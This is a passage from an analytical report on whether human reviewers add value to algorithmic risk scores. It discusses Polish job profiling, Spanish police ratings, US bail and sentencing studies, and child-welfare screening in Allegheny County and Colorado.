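In Poland, *r* was about 1%. If 1% of profiles were wrong, clerks could have corrected all of them. If 10% were wrong, they corrected at most a tenth, and if 20% were wrong, at most a twentieth. Given what the auditors and the job centres said about the system, an error rate near 1% is hard to believe. Unless clerks were correcting many profiles through the interview answers, they probably missed most of the errors. The reasons clerks gave, lack of time and fear of supervisors, also suggest rubber-stamping.

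Spain's reviews are harder to judge because wrong scores are difficult to count. If 10% of scores were wrong, a 5% override rate would let officers correct at most half of them. According to interior ministry figures, 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. But a woman who is attacked again may still have had the right score on the evidence available, since a low score doesn't rule out another attack.

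Officers may disagree with some of the 95% of scores they leave unchanged. They can only raise scores, so an officer who thinks a score is too high has no way to record this. An officer who is worried about a woman may also mark a doubtful indicator as present, and then have no need to raise the resulting score.

Other data could help to tell careful agreement from rubber-stamping:

| What to measure | Likely result if the tool is accurate and reviewers are careful | Likely result if reviewers rubber-stamp |
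|---|---|---|
| How reviewers handle test files containing deliberate mistakes | They catch most of the mistakes | They miss most of them |
| How a second officer rates the same case without seeing the score | Usually the same as the score | Different from the score much more often than 5% of the time |
| What happens when workload rises but the mix of cases stays the same | The override rate barely changes | The override rate falls |
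| Which scores reviewers change | Mostly those near a cut-off or with important facts missing from the form | Hardly any, or no clear pattern |

Reviewers can pay no attention and do little harm as long as the tool is accurate. Test files are especially useful because they can reveal this inattention before the tool makes a mistake. The blind rating has a weakness, because the second officer may disagree with the score and be wrong. On workload, Eticas cites research suggesting that officers in Spain relied on the system more when the pandemic gave them extra work, but the pandemic may also have changed the kinds of cases they saw.

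Officers' decisions to raise women's scores are hard to test, because a higher score brings protection that may prevent the attack the officer feared. Comparing what later happened to these women with what happened to women whose scores officers left unchanged could therefore make good overrides look mistaken. Ethical and legal constraints rule out a randomised control group, but researchers could compare women just above and just below a cut-off, who are much alike but get different protection. They could then estimate how much protection reduces violence and use that to correct the first comparison. This would work only if officers weren't adjusting their answers to get women above the cut-off.

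Wagner's demand that reviewers change decisions regularly gives agencies a reasonable prompt to investigate when they don't, but it would make a bad target. Suppose a tool gets 10 of 1,000 cases wrong and an agency requires reviewers to override 5% of its results, or 50 cases. Even if they find all 10 errors, the other 40 changes turn right answers into wrong ones, so errors rise from 10 to 40. Inattentive reviewers could meet the same target by changing files at random. An agency that wants a target could set one for the share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch in test files, and limit how many correct results they change.

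## Bail and sentencing scores in the United States: what judges' overrides do

American judges override risk scores far more often than Polish clerks or Spanish police officers do. In one large city, judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of bail cases. That rate is too high to be rubber-stamping, but overrides help defendants only if they are better than the recommendations they replace. Garrett and Monahan argued in *Judging Risk*, a law review article, that the debate over whether scores are valid or biased had neglected how judges use them. Economists and statisticians have since studied that use in several states.

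### What a bail score predicts

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision, demand money as a guarantee, or order detention. In many courts, the judge receives a risk score before deciding.

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed one of the most prominent scores, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime before trial. It scores the first two risks from 1 to 6 and gives the third a yes-or-no flag. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), it uses the defendant's age and criminal history, mainly past convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender.

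A separate table, the Decision-Making Framework, turns each combination of these scores into a recommendation for the judge. Local officials, such as judges, prosecutors and public defenders, fill in the table together, as *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains, and their choices reflect local policy, state law and the money available for supervision. Two counties can therefore make different recommendations for the same defendant with the same scores. A judge who overrides a recommendation may think that the score is wrong about this defendant's risk, or may object only to how many people the county locks up.

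### The missing outcomes

A judge's overrides are hard to check because some defendants are kept in jail. Defendants in jail can't miss court or commit a crime in their neighbourhood, so nobody learns what they would have done if released.

A judge's decision to override the algorithm is harder to evaluate when it leads to detention than when it leads to release. If a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, and that person is arrested again, the mistake is visible to both judges and researchers. Neither gets such feedback when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, because no later event can prove the judge wrong. Looking only at released defendants can also make the algorithm seem more accurate than it is. If a judge recognizes the most dangerous people among those with low scores and keeps them in jail, the low scorers who are released will seem safer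 than low scorers are as a group.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, calculated how much the gap matters in their data on 62 bail judges. If every detained defendant would have behaved perfectly, up to 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. If every one of them would have offended or missed court, the figure could be 0%. Any claim about the accuracy of overrides depends on how the researcher fills in those missing outcomes. (Laboratory experiments such as Green and Chen's avoid the problem by using past defendants whose outcomes are known.)

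### Kentucky and Virginia: recommendations that wore off

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants whose risk score was below a certain cut-off. The economist Alex Albright compared cases below the cut-off with cases above it, before and after the change. A general shift in judges' attitudes should have affected both groups, so a change in only one group suggests that the recommendation caused it. Albright found that the recommendation raised the number of decisions without money bail by 30–40% in marginal cases.

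Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives judges "cover". If a released defendant commits a crime, judges can put some of the blame on the recommendation only if they followed it. The Polish clerks who feared trouble with their supervisors were in a similar position. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct before trial barely changed, so public scrutiny made the judges agree with the algorithm more without noticeably improving their decisions.

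Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the Kentucky effect faded as judges gradually returned to their old habits, so an evaluation of only the first few months would have reported a success. Even at first, the number of people who left jail rose much less than the change in bail-setting suggested. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that judges also differed greatly in how readily they released low-risk defendants.

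Virginia uses a score at a later stage, when judges sentence people for felonies. The state abolished parole in 1994, which meant longer prison terms for violent offenders. To make room for them, according to the article *Assessing Risk*, it adopted a risk score to help judges keep some non-violent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges clearly paid attention to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the study detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Its 2019 version also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

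Part of the explanation was that judges were consistently more lenient than the recommendations towards young defendants, who score as high-risk because young people reoffend more. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences on the ground that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same act, and blame was not part of the score. These overrides would be errors if the judges' aim were to predict reoffending, but at sentencing they had good legal and moral reasons not to make that their aim.

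### A test of 62 bail judges

Bail offers a fairer test, at least in the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied. The law there directs judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. Judges may not use bail to punish defendants or reward them for admitting guilt. Because the aim is this narrow, a judge whose decisions lead to more misconduct without releasing more people is doing the job worse.

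The data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own algorithm, which was similar in form to the PSA, recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of those defendants and detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released. The recommendation still influenced judges somewhat, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it switched from "release" to "detain".

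To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Let *M* be the share of a judge's released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. Let *A* be the share who would have done so if the court had released the same number of people in order of their scores, lowest first. The judge's result is

*Δ = M − A*

A positive *Δ* means the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm, but applies a more lenient threshold, may override hundreds of recommendations and still have a *Δ* of zero.

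*M* is easy to observe, but *A* includes people who were actually in jail. The researchers estimated it from differences between judges:

1. The court assigned judges by shift, so judges working at comparable times saw a similar mix of defendants.
2. Among defendants below any given score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against that judge's release rate.
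3. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had gone home.
4. They repeated this for different scores, which gave them *A* at every release rate they needed.

The judges did worse than the algorithm, with an average *Δ* of 2.4 percentage points. Following the algorithm's actual recommendations would have meant releasing just over 80% of people, compared with the 83% the judges released. The researchers estimate that 13.8% of the people released under those recommendations would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. They also estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than a lottery.

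A lottery would have done better because the estimated misconduct rate if all defendants had been released was 14.7%, which is lower than the rate among those the judges chose to release. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so judges were detaining people who were safer, on average, than the ones they let out. But the 9% is uncertain, because the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would move the 9% by about six points. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13.2 to 14.7 incidents per 100 defendants, counting at most one per person.

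The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%, so the study does not firmly establish that most judges did worse than chance. The finding that most did worse than the algorithm is much more secure. That share stays at 87% or more when the researchers use weaker assumptions about the missing outcomes, and it is 91% when they weight each type of misconduct by its social cost. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, the share is 90%.

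The setting limits how widely the result applies. These judges generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or either lawyer, then announced the decision over a video link in a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. That is close to Bainbridge's "impossible task". A judge who listens to both sides for half an hour might do better, but we can't tell from this study.

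### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Defenders of human review can fairly cite them, though the margin of error on that share runs from zero to about a fifth. The evidence that judges differ consistently from each other is stronger. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

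The researchers then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. They put a judge in the weaker group only if the data showed at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm. On average, the stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

The two groups of judges overrode equally often and at similar scores, so a judge's override rate did not indicate skill. Experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not predict skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. This difference may be real, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, which gives roughly a one in three chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

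The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't use. The researchers modeled each group's habits to estimate how its judges would have done if they had always responded the same way to the facts behind the score. The two groups' habits gave almost the same results, slightly worse than the algorithm's. Departing from those habits improved the stronger judges' results and worsened the weaker judges' results.

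The case reports show some of the reasons. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. Money bail requires the judge to guess what a defendant can afford, and a wrong guess can release someone dangerous or keep someone harmless in jail over a few hundred dollars. The stronger judges relied more on supervision, drug and alcohol treatment, and orders to stay away from a victim.

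The weaker judges also overreacted when a defendant out on bail was arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime. A different judge had usually released that defendant, but over the next four shifts the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The stronger judges' rate did not measurably change. Across all judges, the release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 points.

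In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to set money bail. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. This suggests that teaching judges which unscored facts to look at might help. Identifying the judges who deserve more freedom would be harder, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank them reliably.

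### A trial in Wisconsin that points the other way

All the judges in that city saw a score, so the study can't show what they would have done without one. Kosuke Imai and colleagues made that comparison in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. From 2017 to 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave on a written promise to return.

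The PSA made little overall difference to what judges decided or to what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), examined whether the PSA made the decisions more accurate. Nobody can observe what defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, so the total number of unnecessary bail orders is unknown. Because the trial was randomised, however, the difference between the groups with and without scores can be calculated. Suppose (with invented numbers) that judges give signature bonds to 600 people who then stay out of trouble in the group without scores, and to 620 in an equally large group with scores. Chance should have put about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond in each group, so judges in the second group would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 20 fewer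 people.

On this measure, the PSA's recommendations did not make judges more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. It would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white defendants than on white ones.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues tested how well the algorithm ranks defendants, since they let it release as many people as each judge did. The Dane County analysis tested the recommendation, including the county's decision about where to draw the line. A score can rank people well and still produce poor recommendations if local officials set the threshold for cash bail too low. A better table might fix that problem, and *Safe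 Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the Dane County data to look for one that remains simple enough to inspect. The judges' opportunities also differed, since those in Dane County decided at a live hearing, with information beyond the PSA and the facts behind it.

One county's judges may not be typical, and even a randomised trial measures a score's effect only on the particular people who use it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the same data to simulate additional judges with various biases and shows how the estimated effect shifts.

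More evidence is coming from a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, described in *Triage Score* (2026). Judges there decide entirely from an electronic file containing the charges, a police statement, any criminal record they choose to look up and, in some randomly chosen cases, the PSA. The researchers have obtained these files, so they can see almost everything the judge saw and should be able to test directly whether judges get anything useful from the information the score ignores.

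### Three findings that people run together

Critics of judicial discretion sometimes cite this research for a claim that combines three points, each resting on different evidence: that judges keep overriding the scores, that the scores are accurate, and that Black defendants suffer from the overrides.

| Finding | Main evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges override often | Angelova and colleagues: 18% of cases, and more than half of recommendations to detain | The rate depends on where local officials set the cut-off |
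| Overrides are on average less accurate than the score | Angelova and colleagues: 2.4 points more misconduct at the same release rate | One city, with very short hearings; the Dane County recommendations did worse than the judge |
| Overrides fall harder on Black defendants | Albright: Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones with the same score | Two people with the same score may differ in ways the judge can see |

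Albright's result shows unequal treatment of people the algorithm rates as equally risky. It does not show that the extra departures were mistakes, because judges also know things that aren't in the score. The Kentucky judges might have been responding to details of the charge, but that wouldn't explain why such details counted against Black defendants more often. The less charitable explanation, that judges saw the same risk and treated it differently, fits the result at least as well.

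The study of the mid-Atlantic city comes closer to settling this, because it compares white and non-white defendants who would have been equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges produced a smaller racial gap in release than the algorithm would have. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so there was no general trade-off between accuracy and fairness in this city. But the comparison groups all non-white defendants together, and the benchmark algorithm has racial gaps of its own.

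These inequalities matter even when a reform helps everybody. Suppose judges used to set money bail for 60 out of every 100 low-scoring defendants, whether Black or white, and a new recommendation reduced this to 30 for white defendants and 40 for Black defendants. Both groups would be better off, but the judges' overrides would have created a racial gap, since the recommendation was the same for both groups.

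### Should the judge decide at all?

If most judges do worse when they override a good algorithm, a court could let the algorithm decide alone. The best-known argument for this draws on *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which used bail records from New York City. In its simulations, releasing people strictly in order of predicted risk could have reduced crime without changing the number of people in jail, or greatly reduced the jail population without increasing crime. Angelova and colleagues built the same kind of algorithm for the city they studied. It outperformed the official score by 0.4 percentage points and also outperformed 95% of judges.

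They also estimate the value of removing the judges' discretion. Automated decisions at the existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences and missed court dates a year, which they value at $2.8 million. Releasing everybody would free about 1,950 more people a year and bring in about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. This larger gain comes from locking up fewer people, which a legislature could order without an algorithm. However, the $58 million leaves out the cost of the additional misconduct, and the researchers deliberately set a low cost for each offence, valuing a crime against a person as an assault rather than a murder.

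The usual reply is that a just decision involves more than avoiding the predicted event. At sentencing this seems right. Norval Morris, an influential theorist of punishment, argued that what an offender deserves should set an upper limit on the sentence, and that a court may consider risk only below that limit. *Assessing Risk* reports that most approaches to risk scores in sentencing have followed him. An algorithm that predicts reoffending can't determine what an offender deserves, so somebody has to, and Virginia's judges were partly trying to do this when they were lenient towards young offenders.

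The argument that judges override scores to serve other aims is weaker at bail, because the law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied ruled those aims out. A judge there who released a defendant to save the defendant's job, whatever the risk, would be breaking the rules. Anyone who thinks the job should count is objecting to the statute, and letting each judge depart from it is a poor remedy, because some judges used their discretion badly. Another objection is that the scores predict new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, rather than new crimes. But judges who rely on arrest records have the same problem, so this is a reason to distrust both the scores and the judges' decisions.

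At bail, someone still has to decide how much risk justifies jail, because ranking defendants doesn't settle that. In Dane County, the officials who filled in the table made that decision, and on the trial's evidence they made it badly enough that judges improved on the recommendations. Automation would have kept the officials' choice in force, and nobody could have softened it in a particular case. The result would have been much like the Dutch student grants system, where whoever wrote the rules held the important discretion.

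Kentucky has tried removing judges from only one kind of case, with a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) reports that the programme cut total hours of detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Whether the programme is worthwhile depends on how one weighs time in jail against missed hearings, a tradeoff that the public can see and debate.

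The same idea could apply to scores. A recommendation to release would take effect at once, and a recommendation to detain would go to a judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, this would have eliminated slightly more than half of all overrides, the ones that kept people in jail against the algorithm's advice and that no later event could prove wrong. Judges could still have released people the algorithm recommended detaining. The drawback is that the rule would also release defendants with a low score but a serious warning in the file, such as a threat to a witness, whom a good judge would have detained. A court could send those cases to a judge too, provided it kept the list of warnings short and checked that they predicted misconduct.

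## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County: a case where reviewers corrected errors

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can correct an algorithm's errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. After the county introduced a risk score in 2016, a technical fault gave hotline staff wrong scores for some families. In many of those cases, the staff still made the decision that the correct score would have supported. They also had more information than the bail judges who decided in a few minutes from a written report.

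### From the call to the decision

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. State law requires it to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. Hotline staff have discretion over the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps them decide which of these to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe the process in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*:

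1. A screener reviews the allegation and looks up the family in the county's data warehouse, which holds records of earlier child welfare cases, arrests and the use of other county services.
2. The screener runs the tool. For each child in the household, it uses county records to estimate the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts this into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. (The original version also predicted whether someone would report the child again.)
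3. The screener weighs the score together with everything else and recommends whether to investigate. If the score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate. If the score is low and there are no young children, the tool recommends against it.
4. A supervisor makes the final decision. Overriding the high-risk default requires the supervisor's explicit approval, but overriding a low-risk recommendation does not.
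5. If the county investigates, a caseworker from another office, who doesn't see the score, visits the home.

Before 2016, screeners could look at the same records, but the county gave little guidance on how to use them and couldn't tell whether screeners had looked. Screeners almost never found out what happened to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### When the scores were wrong

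The fault caused some database queries to return zero instead of, for instance, a family's earlier contacts with child welfare. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The county disclosed the problem and shared its data with De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020). For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores and compared the staff's decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores. Their data cover 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

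Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screening staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and only about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have treated families with the same score alike. Caseworkers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Since the caseworkers didn't see the score, their decisions give some independent support to the screeners' judgment.

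Staff did less well when the score was too high. Except at the top of the scale, they showed little sign of correcting overstated scores. At the top, they investigated 66% of all the families that the tool flagged for a default investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong flags (*d* in the earlier arithmetic), but they must also have overridden nearly a third of the right ones (*f*), so *d* was only moderately higher than *f*. That comparison is a little unfair to the staff, because a correctly calculated flag doesn't prove that a family needs a visit. The county may have investigated the family a month earlier, or the new allegation may be trivial.

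Staff may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. They could have formed a view from the call and the records, and that view could have agreed with the corrected score because both drew on the same history. This makes no difference to the family, but it means the study doesn't show that people can detect a faulty algorithm by looking at its output.

Some corrected scores also used information that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If an investigation revealed that information, the families that staff chose to investigate could have ended up with higher corrected scores, which would have made the staff look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to matter as much as the fault itself.

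The staff also took the tool into account. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk families before the county introduced it and 71% afterwards, while their overall rate stayed at around 45%.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that the tool on its own would have produced a wider racial gap in investigations than the workers who used it. The county then sent them a corrected dataset, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The new figures for reports on which staff had discretion were:

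| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Under the simulated rule, the county would have investigated every child in the highest of three risk bands, or 58% of all children. Workers investigated about 47%, so part of the difference comes from the rule being stricter. Strictness doesn't explain all of it, because the county would have investigated Black children 36% more often than white children using the tool alone, compared with 16% more often when workers decided.

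The disparity in the workers' own decisions hardly changed after the county introduced the tool. The workers "reduced" the disparity only in comparison with an automated system that the county never ran and, as Rittenhouse and colleagues point out, never intended to run. The comparison is still useful to anyone considering removing the workers.

The original paper suggested that the smaller gap came with lower accuracy, since the tool alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children and the workers were correct for only 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool scored 48.4% and the workers 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which is more accurate. The smaller gap may still have come with lower accuracy, but the study that first suggested this no longer supports it.

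They also doubt that this is a fair measure of the workers, and compare it to judging a player "at a game they are not actually playing". The tool predicts events over the next two years. Workers concentrate on whether the child is safe now, according to *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on harms that developers could identify before building an AI system. If a screener closes a report because the child is safe today, and a new crisis leads to foster care 18 months later, the decision counts as an error even though the screener may have been right about the child's safety at the time.

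Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 to see whether the tool had changed the racial gap in workers' decisions to investigate. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced, but part of that reduction disappeared in later years. Among the highest-scoring reports, the gap shrank by 6.0 points, about 65% of its earlier size in that group, and that reduction lasted.

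The county investigates most of the highest-scoring reports by default. The gap therefore narrowed most where the county most restricted workers' discretion, which complicates using Allegheny as an argument for giving workers more freedom. Workers seem to have been fairer than the tool would have been alone, and a default based on the tool seems to have made them fairer than before.

The second finding is less certain. Two of the three authors built the tool and have an interest in a data analytics company, and a comparison of the years before and after 2016 can't rule out every other change as a cause. Stapleton and colleagues found almost no change in the gap, counting children rather than reports and using data that began only in 2015.

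### A randomised trial in Colorado

A large county in Colorado tried a similar tool, from the same lead developer, between November 2020 and March 2022. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on the randomised trial, which covered 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers read out the new allegations and decided which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could also see a score from 1 to 20. The tool calculated the score mainly from the family's history with child welfare and did not use the current allegation. Unlike Allegheny, the county set no default for high scores.

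Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's decisions. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries (p = 0.068). They also did better by 0.05 standard deviations on an index of six types of visit that can indicate maltreatment (p = 0.046). This evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming, because the injury result alone is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not the index that combines them.

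The teams investigated about 30% of families with or without the score, and having it did not make them investigate more of the high-scoring ones. They chose different families within each score level, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Caseworkers found injuries on about 11% of the children they investigated when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Teams that had seen a score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could think harder about what the caller was reporting.

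The trial tested the effect of giving workers a score rather than the effect of adding a reviewer to an algorithm. State law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They assumed that it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and that none of the other children whom workers had investigated would have been worse off without an investigation. Even with the second assumption, which favours the algorithm, the teams with scores appeared to do slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result reflects well on the workers, but it does not support the abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation.

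### What the screeners knew that the algorithm didn't

The caller's account gives a reviewer a reason to disagree with a correctly calculated score. In Colorado, a score of 15 corresponds to a 14% chance that the child will enter foster care within two years, and a score of 20 to a 48% chance. Suppose the caller describes something that is six times as common in families whose child enters foster care in that period as in other families with the same score (the six is invented). For a child with a score of 15, the odds of entering foster care rise from 14:86 to 84:86, a probability of about 49%, which is close to that for a score of 20.

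If the screener instead raises the estimate because the file contains three earlier reports, the screener is counting those reports twice, since the score already takes them into account. A screener with only the file again faces Bainbridge's "impossible task". The fault in Allegheny was an exception because the tool had treated parts of some families' histories as zeros, so even the ordinary case file contained information that the score did not reflect.

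Extra information isn't enough to make reviewers correct errors, though. Polish job centre clerks had just interviewed the people they were profiling and still almost never disagreed with the computer. The weaker bail judges used facts the algorithm lacked and made worse decisions as a result. After talking to county staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues pointed to several other conditions that probably helped in Allegheny.

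Screeners had time to check the original records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret case histories without a score. The tool gave them only a score, without an explanation or a list of inputs. With a list, screeners might have spotted the fault, but they might also have decided that they didn't need to look at the original records.

Screeners could also disagree with little difficulty. Staff declined to investigate about a third of the flagged families, even though each of those decisions needed a supervisor's approval. A supervisor who regularly approves overrides shows screeners that disagreeing is part of the job. The Polish clerks, by contrast, feared trouble with their supervisors.

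Some of these advantages may not last. A screener hired today learns the work with the score already on the screen, and may never develop the skill that protected families during the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised this worry, but their data end in 2017.

Grimon and Mills argue that if the law will keep people in charge anyway, an agency should make sure those people know some things the algorithm doesn't, even if that means giving the algorithm less data. This did little harm in Colorado, because the tool couldn't have used the text of new allegations, which the state's servers did not hold. Elsewhere, an algorithm that could read the allegation might decide better than a person with a weaker algorithm. Withholding the allegation would then keep the reviewer useful but lead to worse decisions about children.

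### The agency's decisions as the measure of its errors

The Allegheny studies mostly assess the hotline's decisions by what the child welfare system did next. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a decision not to investigate as a mistake if the child entered foster care within six months. They found that such mistakes became 22% rarer for white families and 11% rarer for Black families after the county introduced the tool.

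These measures miss harm that nobody reports. Suppose the county closes 100 reports without investigating, and a child is in danger in ten of those homes. If callers report only three of the ten again within two months, the county's records will show 97 good decisions when there were 90. Families in frequent contact with police, schools or clinics are also more likely to be reported again, so the records will reveal more of the mistakes made about them. An investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, which makes the decision to investigate look right.

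The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years", but the tool predicts court-ordered removal. The Colorado trial mostly avoids this problem by using hospital records, but it can't show whether Allegheny's default for high scores prevents injuries.

Screeners also cannot correct the tool's design by reviewing individual cases. The ACLU's audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, examines how design choices can work as policy decisions, such as where to set the threshold for the high-risk default and whether to show the highest score in the household or an average. A screener who thinks the threshold is too low can ask a supervisor to override it for one family, but the same threshold will apply to the next.

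County officials also defend the tool by telling reporters that social workers can override it if they disagree, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. Allegheny has more justification for this argument than most agencies, because its staff demonstrably use that power and made up for many scores that were too low. But the argument doesn't address the objection that the county shouldn't use a family's arrests and past use of public services to decide whether to investigate it, which would apply even if every score were calculated perfectly.

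## Experiments on people who review algorithms

In Allegheny County, researchers could see how staff handled wrong scores only because a technical fault had produced some. Experimenters can measure what the reviewer contributes by creating errors deliberately, choosing at random who sees the algorithm's advice, and comparing each answer with a correct one.

Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran an early experiment of this kind in 2019 with lay people recruited online. Participants read short descriptions of past defendants and predicted whether each would get into trouble before trial. Those who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but still did worse than the score alone. They could not reliably judge the score's accuracy or their own. The score also led them to make higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

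### When review helps and when it hurts

Lay people guessing about defendants might be an unusually bad case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement most oversight mandates describe.

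To combine experiments with different measures, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g = (M₁ − M₂) / s*

where *M₁* and *M₂* are the average results of the two arrangements and *s* is the typical spread of results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

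The gain of 0.64 is a reason to give officials AI advice, but it doesn't show that an AI needs an official to check it. Whether adding a person helps depends on who is better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One of the pooled experiments shows the split clearly, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

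| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

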